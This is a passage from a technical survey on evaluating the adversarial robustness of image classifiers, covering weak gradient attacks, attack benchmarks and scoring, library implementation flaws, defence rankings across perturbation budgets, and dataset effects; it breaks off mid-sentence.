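*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reported that reinforcement learning makes image classifiers much harder to attack with gradients. During training, the network samples a class for each image and receives a reward if the class is correct. Half of the time, the training algorithm picks a class uniformly at random instead. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 88.50%, compared with 90.74% after ordinary supervised training. Under 250 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7, its accuracy was 55.77%, compared with 5.00% for the supervised network.

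The budget is 14 times the usual 0.5, so an accuracy of 55.77% should raise suspicion. Zou and colleagues' results in another norm show that this accuracy is far too high. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 16/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most 3.48, so every adversarial example found within that ℓ∞ budget is also within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 or 7. The same reasoning applies to the smaller budgets in this table, which shows the results for the network trained by reinforcement learning.

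| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ budget that fits inside it | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.17% | 2/255 | 71.88% |
| 1.0 | 70.11% | 4/255 | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 8/255 | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 16/255 | 4.18% |
| 7.0 | 55.77% | 16/255 | 4.18% |

Assuming both sets of results come from the same trained network, its true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7 is at most 4.18%, and the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples for more than half of the test images. The attack was also too weak on the supervised network, where the ℓ∞ results lower the upper bound on robust accuracy from 5.00% to 0.29%.

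Other checks also suggest that the direct attack was weak. Adversarial examples made on the supervised network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its accuracy under the direct attack. Under AutoAttack, the reinforcement-learning network's advantage almost disappeared. Its accuracy was 16.71% under APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 15.42% for the supervised network, and 11.96% under Square, compared with 11.6%.

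The ℓ2 attack also fails the test on an undefended network. An ordinary ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, kept 46.08% accuracy under the same attack, and a pretrained version kept 67.61%. A weak attack is a more likely explanation than the one Zou and colleagues suggest, that the deeper architecture is naturally more robust. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the first section had no robust accuracy at 8/255, a budget that allows much smaller changes.

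Zou and colleagues attribute the effect to small gradients with unstable directions. But their ℓ2 attack divides each gradient by its length, so a gradient's size should not affect the attack's steps unless that size is close to zero. The unstable directions are a more plausible cause. The average cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the supervised network and around −0.2 for the other network. A negative value means the attack tends to reverse direction, which can happen when its steps are too large. They used a fixed step of 0.3, so an obvious next test would be to use a smaller or adaptive step.

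Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone does not remove adversarial examples, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The evidence for the combination is better than for reinforcement learning alone. Under PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞, the combination had 38.49% accuracy, compared with 25.08% for supervised adversarial training. It was also more accurate on examples made on the ordinary network (30.88% compared with 9.53%) and under Square (32.41% compared with 19.55%). These last two attacks do not use the model's gradients, so gradient masking alone would not explain the advantage against them.

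The cause of this advantage is still uncertain. The reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training images, while the supervised networks trained for 100. On CIFAR-100, the advantage under Square was only 1.19 percentage points, and supervised adversarial training did slightly better under APGD with cross-entropy. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of adversarial training and use an attack designed for the combined defence.

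## How attacks are compared with one another

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones. Many of these comparisons use different models, perturbation budgets and amounts of computation, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and found that only a few consistently came close to the best result.

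### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same models, images, norm and amount of computation for both, and the same rule for deciding which perturbation counts as the result.

The usual unit of computation is the query, which is one forward or backward pass through the model. A step of PGD takes two queries, while a step of Square takes one. Comparing attacks by their number of steps therefore favours those that use more queries per step.

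Random restarts can make a comparison unfair in the same way. Suppose a paper compares two attacks "at 100 steps", but runs the new one from five random starting points. The new attack then uses 1,000 queries per image and the old one uses 200, so the new one might do better only because it searched for longer. Searching for good settings can add even more queries that the step count doesn't include. In the Carlini–Wagner test described earlier, the search for the constant c took about 400,000 queries per image.

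The number of queries is only a rough measure of how much computation an attack needs, because some attacks do a lot of computation outside the model. In an ℓ1 test on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD, although it used fewer queries. They report running time separately because it depends on the hardware and the code.

An attack can also find an adversarial example and then discard it. The worked PGD example succeeded at its sixth step, but a seventh would raise x₂ to 0.65 again and return the score to 0.025 and the answer to "cat". A program that returns the last image would succeed with six steps and fail with seven. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

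### The query counter

Cinà and colleagues place each model inside a program that counts the queries for each image. The limit is 2,000 queries, which allows 1,000 steps for a typical attack. After that, the program returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no more information from the model.

The program also saves the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds at any point. This is fair to the attacks, but a tester who runs the same code without the counter may get a weaker result than the one in the benchmark.

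Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search because the benchmark compares the smallest perturbation for each image. In ℓ∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure, or halves it after each success, until it has one budget that fails and one that works. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint. The search tries ten budgets, with about 200 queries for each. If an attack needs at least 5/255 to break an image, the first seven budgets are 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5 and 4.5, in units of 1/255.

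The researchers ran the attacks with their default settings, except that they shortened Carlini–Wagner's search to fit the limit. The results therefore compare the attacks as most people would use them, and careful tuning might change the ranking.

Five of the nine target networks are CIFAR-10 models: an undefended one, a certified defence, two kinds of adversarial training, and the k-winners-take-all defence, which masks gradients. The other four are ImageNet models, three of them adversarially trained. The AttackBench project page gives 815 comparisons, but the runs listed in the paper add up to 650: all 102 implementations on each CIFAR-10 model and 35 of the better ones on each ImageNet model.

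### The optimality score

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find the following smallest perturbations.

| | Distances for the four images | Robust accuracy at ε = 3 | Robust accuracy at ε = 5.5 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2, 6, 7, 8 | 75% | 75% | 5.75 |
| Attack B | 4, 5, 5, 8 | 100% | 25% | 5.5 |
| Better result on each image | 2, 5, 5, 8 | 75% | 25% | 5 |

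Attack A looks stronger at ε = 3 and attack B at ε = 5.5, so a paper that reports one budget could support either conclusion. The optimality score of Cinà and colleagues avoids this choice by using the whole robustness-perturbation curve. It compares each attack with the best result that any attack in the benchmark found for each image:

score = (c · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (c · ε₀ − area for the best results).

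Here c is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best results break every image. Each area is measured under its curve from 0 to ε₀. In the example, c is 1, ε₀ is 8 and the areas equal the average distances. Attack A scores (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5) = 0.75, and attack B scores (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5) ≈ 0.83. Taking the better result on each image gives a score of 1. An attack that breaks no images within ε₀ scores 0.

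The benchmark calculates this score for each model and then averages it over the models.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) also ranks attacks by the area between each attack's curve and a best curve. At each budget, the best curve uses the single attack that gives the lowest accuracy on the whole test set. Choosing the best attack separately for each image is at least as strong, since two attacks may break different images. The budget can also include compute time, by adding a multiple of it to the perturbation size.

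They built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known ones, such as the loss and the optimiser, and none was best at every budget. Their MNIST results also show why it is a poor idea to rank attacks by a single point on the curve. DeepFool and FAB lowered accuracy very quickly at small ℓ2 budgets but never got it below 1%, so both counted as complete failures when attacks were ranked by the budget needed to reach 1%.

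### The leading attacks

The table shows the average optimality scores of the two leading attacks on CIFAR-10 and the leading attack on ImageNet.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD |

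Only σ-zero has a large lead. In ℓ2, DDN and APGD have equal averages but different weaknesses. DDN scored lower on the k-winners-take-all model (83.2% against 92.8%), and APGD scored lower on the model with a certified defence (81.1% against 88.7%).

FAB's average score depends even more on which models are tested. The attack's original code scored 96.8% in ℓ2 on the undefended network but only 1.4% on k-winners-take-all. Its average over the five CIFAR-10 models is 74.5%, and without k-winners-take-all it would be 92.8%. A tester should therefore choose an attack by its results on similar models. The average is mainly useful when nothing is known about the model.

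Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step. None of those ranked first uses a fixed step size. These attacks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only weak evidence about what makes an attack strong. Sheatsley and colleagues swapped one part of an attack at a time and found that the benefit of a part depended on the data, the threat model and the other parts.

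Members of the AttackBench team developed several of the leading attacks, including σ-zero and DDN, though APGD, which leads in ℓ∞, comes from outside the team. The team's involvement is a reason for others to repeat the tests, which the public code allows.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code averaged a score of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library averaged 26%. On one adversarially trained model, the original scored 97% and the ART version 3%.

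Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to a default setting. ART runs APGD from five random starting points, while the original code runs it from one. If each run uses its full share of queries, five runs at one budget take about 1,000 queries, so the 2,000-query limit stops the search after two of the ten planned budgets, before it has found the smallest budget that works.

The number of restarts probably doesn't fully explain the 65-point gap in ℓ1. ART has the same default in the other norms, where the gap is much smaller (71.5% against 92.9% in ℓ2, and 77.5% against 97.5% in ℓ∞). The original entry in ℓ1 is a version of APGD designed for that norm, while ART's appears to be the general version. If so, part of the gap comes from comparing two different algorithms.

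A similar doubt applies to the ImageNet results. The version of APGD in AdvLib, another library, scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97% in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the ratio loss by default and that the original code ran with cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the original code scored 92.9% and AdvLib's version 90.8%, so another difference between the programs may have contributed to the ImageNet result.

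Other problems were programming errors. DeepFool in Torchattacks could fail on a batch of images if one of them had a certain label, and FMN in Foolbox crashed when run with the ℓ0 norm. Torchattacks' version of APGD stopped after one forward pass when given images in batches, but it was among the best ℓ∞ attacks when given one image at a time.

A new attack that beats APGD in a comparison may have beaten only a poor library implementation of it. Before comparing attacks, a researcher should run the library's version and the original code on the same model and check that they agree.

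### Where the score can mislead

The optimality score depends on which attacks are in the pool, and adding an attack can reverse the order of two others. If the earlier example also included an attack C that needs distances of 9, 9, 9 and 4, C would be poor on three images but the best on the fourth. The best distances would then be 2, 5, 5 and 4, so ε₀ would fall from 8 to 5.

The area stops at ε₀, so every distance above 5 now counts as 5. The average distance becomes 4.25 for attack A and 4.75 for attack B, while the best results average 4. Attack A still scores 0.75, but attack B's score falls from 0.83 to 0.25, even though neither attack has changed.

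A single very robust image can push the scores up and close together, hiding real differences between attacks on ordinary images. Suppose the pool contains only A and B, and both need a distance of 40 on a fifth image. Then ε₀ is 40 and the scores rise to 0.98 and 0.99, although the attacks differ by as much as before on the first four images.

The published scores also seem to be calculated incorrectly when attacks fail. In ℓ2, Torchattacks' APGD "succeeded" on 5.2% of the images for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, but the network misclassifies these images even without an attack (its clean accuracy is 94.78%). The formula gives such an attack a score of 0, but the results table lists 66.2%. The leading attacks' CIFAR-10 scores are probably unaffected, because those attacks succeeded on at least 98.7% of the images.

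### Combining attacks under a query limit

No attack scored 100% in any norm, so a combination can do better than any single attack. The combinations in the table at the end of the section on attacks come from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis and colleagues, July 2026), which chose from seven attacks. Most of these could also run from five random starting points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

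They first ran the whole pool on 17 models and recorded the smallest perturbation for each image after every ten queries. From these records, a computer can work out the score of any combination without attacking the models again. The best combination is still too hard to find by trying them all, so they used a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 for each run.
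3. Make the change that raises the average optimality score most per extra query.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or no change helps.

For example, if 200 more queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.4 points and 600 more for another would raise it by 0.6, the algorithm adds the 200 queries to the first attack. It never removes queries it has already assigned, so the combination for 8,000 queries includes the one for 4,000, and the combination for 12,000 includes both. A tester can therefore start with the smallest combination and extend it later.

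A greedy choice may miss two attacks that work well only together, so the selected set is not guaranteed to be the best possible. However, the set does carry over to new models. On 13 models that the algorithm had not used, the average scores were within 0.4 points of those on the original 17.

Scionis and colleagues then compared the combinations with AutoAttack on these 13 models. The table shows the average optimality scores and the number of models on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

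| Norm | Average score, AutoAttack | Average score, combination | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison over the whole curve favours the combinations in two ways. First, the best results in the formula come from the pool of Scionis and colleagues, which includes the attacks in the combinations but not AutoAttack. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than any attack in the pool, the best results don't improve. Second, the algorithm chose the combinations to maximise this score.

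AutoAttack's curve is also only an approximation. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. If robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 4 and 20% at ε = 8, the line gives 40% at ε = 6, but the attack might lower accuracy to 30% there. The line would then make AutoAttack look weaker than it is, whereas it would make the attack look stronger if the true accuracy were above 40%.

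In ℓ∞ the average scores differ by only 0.34 points, so either problem could explain the difference. AutoAttack was slightly ahead in the results at the usual budget, which need no interpolation and don't depend on the pool. In ℓ2 the direct results confirm that the combinations are stronger.

The two methods used different numbers of queries because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it fools the model on it. On seven of the 13 models in ℓ2, AutoAttack averaged between 5,872 and 7,006 queries per image. The 4,000-query combination gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did on all seven, by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

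AutoAttack averaged fewer than 4,000 queries per image on the ImageNet models, but its weaker results weren't due to a lack of queries. On the model where it left a robust accuracy of 20.3%, it averaged 2,204 queries, and the 4,000-query combination left 16.8%. The average is low because AutoAttack broke most images early. It used about 9,700 queries on each image it failed to break, and the combination broke some of those images with 4,000.

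### Rankings of defences at different budgets

The choice of budget affects comparisons of defences as well as of attacks. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) counted 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences, 12 of which reported results for only one budget. They then tested small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with four methods. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy in ℓ∞.

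| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. These reversals may be larger than among modern models, because the networks had only two convolutional layers and a model trained for a small budget can easily lose its robustness at larger ones. Risse and colleagues also prove that testing a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. For any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

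Scionis and colleagues found that much stronger models changed rank. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under the ℓ∞ norm.

These counts exaggerate the problem at budgets near the usual one. At a very small budget, the ranking is almost the same as by clean accuracy, and at a very large one, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero. A few of the 1,000 test images can then move a model several places.

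The curves themselves are better evidence. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order beyond the usual budget, two ImageNet models with robust accuracies of 53.9% and 45.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Rankings in ℓ∞ at the usual budget therefore seem to hold fairly well at larger ones, at least among these 30 models. The order is less reliable in ℓ2, where a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 58.9% at the usual budget was more robust at larger budgets than one with 71.1%.

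### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index:

index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

The defence frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model in the pool. For example, in a pool of models C and D from the section on measuring accuracy, the smallest perturbations were 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11 for C and 6, 7, 9, 20 and 30 for D, in units of 1/255. Model D is at least as robust on every image, so its curve is the frontier and its index is 1. The index of model C is 6.6/14.4, or 0.46.

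Each area extends to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, so it covers the model's whole curve and equals the model's average smallest perturbation. The index divides all these averages by the same number, so it ranks the models in the same order as the averages do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding another defence to the pool can change the values but can't reverse the order of two existing models, whereas adding a new attack can reverse the order of two attacks.

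It also shares the weakness that very large budgets can decide the result. In the ℓ2 example above, the model that led by 12.2 points at the usual budget has an index of 59.5%, below the other model's 60.4%. If the areas for models C and D stopped at 12/255, model C's index would be 0.72 instead of 0.46. A tester who knows which budgets matter should compare the curves over those budgets.

The index is more useful for comparing norms. The table shows how four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences rank in each norm.

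| Norm used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each of these models ranks first in the norm its developers trained it for. The leader in ℓ∞, the most common leaderboard norm, ranks in the bottom half in the other three. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm, but it does show that a high rank in one norm is no evidence of a high rank in another.

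The order hardly changed with the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, it was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new one without further testing, because more queries can only lower its curve.

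This result, which they call conclusive, holds only for their own attacks. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, so a better attack could lower it below the curve of the defence the tester rejected. The risk is greatest when the established defence masks its gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients.

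## What changes when the dataset changes

The RobustBench models that Bunzel collected average 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet. These averages are not directly comparable because the ℓ∞ budgets differ (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet), as do the image sizes, number of classes, amount of training data and label quality.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on three smaller datasets. The table shows its accuracy at a single budget, 8/255.

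| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.6% | 58.2% |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.8% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.7% | 33.2% |

At ImageNet's usual budget of 4/255, the same architecture reached 56.1%. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore look almost equally hard at their usual budgets (58.2% and 56.1%), but their results are 25 points apart at the same budget.

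More classes give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. If a tester merged "leopard" and "tiger" into one class, confusing them would no longer count as an error, so the model's robust accuracy could only rise or stay the same. But the number of classes doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets, since Flowers-102 and CIFAR-100 have almost the same number and their robust accuracy differs by 20 points.

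The amount of training data matters too, because adversarial training seems to need a lot of it. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, as *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained a network that was robust on 90.3% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.2% of the test images. When they varied the size of the training set, robust accuracy stopped improving at 27,000 images on MNIST but was still rising at the full 50,000 on CIFAR-10.

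### The geometry of the budgets

If each of an image's d values changes by ε, the perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d and ℓ1 length εd. The same ℓ∞ budget therefore allows a much longer perturbation in a larger image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Common ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest ℓ2 length within it | 8.4 | 1.74 | 6.1 |
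| Greatest ℓ1 length within it | 235 | 96 | 2,361 |

An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so under the same ℓ∞ bound ε, the largest allowed perturbation has seven times the ℓ2 length. If ε is halved for ImageNet, the length is still 3.5 times as large.

A larger ℓ2 budget can allow a smaller change per value when the images contain more values. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* uses 2 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, these budgets change each value by 2.3/255 and 1.3/255, respectively.

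Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain why image size can affect robustness even if the picture is the same. They proved that, for most common architectures before training, a typical entry of the network's gradient is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. An ℓ∞ attack moves all d values in the harmful direction, so the loss rises in proportion to ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d. At the same ε, an attack on a 224 × 224 image should therefore raise the loss seven times as much as one on a 32 × 32 image. In their experiments, the effect persisted after training, but strong adversarial training weakened it and eventually removed it.

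### The same pictures at several resolutions

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side to separate the effect of resolution from that of content. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, and measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to make each network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

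This figure, taken for the most robust network at each resolution, fell by a factor of about six on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated pictures as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The food results are easier to interpret because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every resolution. The last two columns of the table convert that network's results into other units.

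| Pixels a side | Mean squared change | Typical change per value | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000316 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 0.000149 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 0.0000865 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 0.0000568 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability increases with resolution. This is true for a fixed budget per value, but with a fixed total ℓ2 budget the larger images are harder to attack. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also reports that vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks rose with resolution for ordinary networks on two ImageNet classes.

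The 20-fold drop on the generated pictures is less reliable evidence about resolution, because it comes from comparing an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels with a different network at 400 pixels that was protected by JPEG compression.

### Changing the pixel values but not the picture

Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values of a dataset while keeping the pictures recognisable, then trained and tested new networks on each version. On CIFAR-10 they used "saturation", which pushes every value away from mid-grey. At level 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and 0.4 becomes 0.17. At infinite saturation, every value is 0 or 1. On MNIST they did the reverse and blurred the edges of the digits to create more grey.

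| Version | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite saturation | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
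| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

From the original CIFAR-10 to saturation level 16, ordinary accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, while robust accuracy rose by 36.2. The attack on CIFAR-10 was PGD with only ten steps, so all the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high, but a weak attack is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In the extreme case where every value is 0 or 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise a 0 only to 0.031, so a network that rounds each value to 0 or 1 recovers the original image exactly. Rounding did not protect the small classifier in the section on weak attacks this way, because the perturbation there was larger than the rounding step.

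Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the attacker has less room because pixel values at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. But when they let the attack go outside that range, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at saturation 8 stayed at 78.1%.

The other explanation was that saturation moves the classes further apart. Distance between classes did correlate with robust accuracy, so they reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white MNIST digits until the average distances matched those of blurred digits. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 still differed, at 89.6% for the blurred digits, 94.9% for the originals and 98.5% for the black-and-white version. Rounding probably explains this result as well. The reduced black-and-white images contain only the values 0.105 and 0.895, which a change of 0.3 cannot push past 0.5, and the average distance doesn't reflect this.

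Less artificial changes can also affect robustness. Gamma correction, which brightens or darkens an image much as a different exposure would, hardly affected clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but changed robust accuracy considerably. A change can even make a dataset harder for ordinary training but easier for adversarial training. When Fashion-MNIST images were reduced to the outlines of the clothes, clean accuracy after ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, while robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

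However, changing the data is no substitute for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that keeps mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment and found only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

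### Distances between classes

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, some altered image may be within ε of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset.

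| Dataset | ε | Smallest distance | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

All four ratios are above 2. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, would still have a ratio of about 11 at the more usual 4/255.

Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. On CIFAR-10, an altered training image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.181 from every training image of another class, so this rule always classifies it correctly. Overlap between classes therefore doesn't explain the low robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

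The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, whereas a real one has only the training images. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any of a cat, a problem that *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls misalignment. Large ℓ∞ distances are also easy to get, since two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. The distances show that robust classification of these images is possible, but give little indication of how hard it is to learn.

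Later work supports this caution. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether the distance between classes predicts the best noise level for training, using random noise rather than attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best level was less than a fifth of the level predicted from that distance. Classes are also not separated in every dataset. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five of 13 datasets contained examples with very similar features but different labels.

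Yang and colleagues' figure for SVHN leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, two of which are copies of the same image with different labels. No classifier can get both copies right, even without an attack. Wrong labels in a test set lower the highest accuracy any model can reach, so this limit varies with the amount of label noise in the dataset.

### Chest X-rays: a different winner on each dataset

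*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues) reviews 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. All 16 used a single dataset, and nine reduced the task to a choice between two labels, such as normal or diseased.

The experiment used seven models that each give scores for 18 diseases. Six share the DenseNet-121 architecture but were trained on different X-ray collections, and the seventh is a ResNet. The attack ran 25 steps of PGD at 1/255 on 5,120 random images from each of the NIH, CheXpert and PadChest datasets.

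An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so Ghamizi and colleagues used two metrics. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the highest-scoring disease matches the label. Top-3 accuracy is the share of the three highest-scoring diseases that match the top three in the labels. The table shows the most robust model in each case, named after its training dataset.

| Test images | Best model, top-1 | Best model, top-3 |
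|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH, 13.8% | PadChest, 34.9% |
| CheXpert | NIH, 34.4% | NIH, 43.0% |
| PadChest | MIMIC, 17.5% | PadChest, 53.6% |

The NIH model was the most robust on CheXpert images by both metrics but came last on PadChest images by top-3 accuracy, with 13.9%. A researcher who had only one of these datasets could have recommended any of three models.

The study is much weaker evidence about which model is most robust. Top-1 robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the attack's budget grew, so the attack was missing adversarial examples. A second attack, aimed at diseases that rarely occur together with the predicted one, lowered the NIH model's top-1 accuracy on NIH images from 13.78% to 2.69%. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that earlier reports of 100% attack success were far from true, but the robust accuracy they measured may be high mainly because their first attack was weak.

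Ghamizi and colleagues don't report clean top-1 or top-3 accuracy, so a low score under attack may partly reflect errors the model also makes without an attack. If an X-ray has only one labelled disease, the other two places in its "top three" go to absent diseases, which are all tied, and the definition has no rule for choosing between them.

### Errors in preparing the images

Many networks first normalise the image by subtracting a mean from each value and dividing by a standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A tester who applies ε = 8/255 after this step changes the pixel values by only about 2/255, a quarter of the intended budget. This can have a very large effect on the measured robust accuracy. The ConvNeXt-B trained for 4/255 on ImageNet, for example, has a robust accuracy of 30.4% at 8/255 and 66.9% at 2/255.

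Clipping images to the range from 0 to 1 after normalisation makes an attack look far stronger than it is. Normalised values run from about −2 to 2, so the clipping itself destroys much of the image.

The simplest solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. This is especially important for networks like those of Ding and colleagues, which normalise each image by its own mean and standard deviation, because no single conversion of ε is correct for every image. The tester should also measure the largest change in the final images, in pixel units.

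Resizing can change the result by a few points. ConvNeXt-B learned from images of 224 × 224 pixels, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 was highest at 256 × 256:

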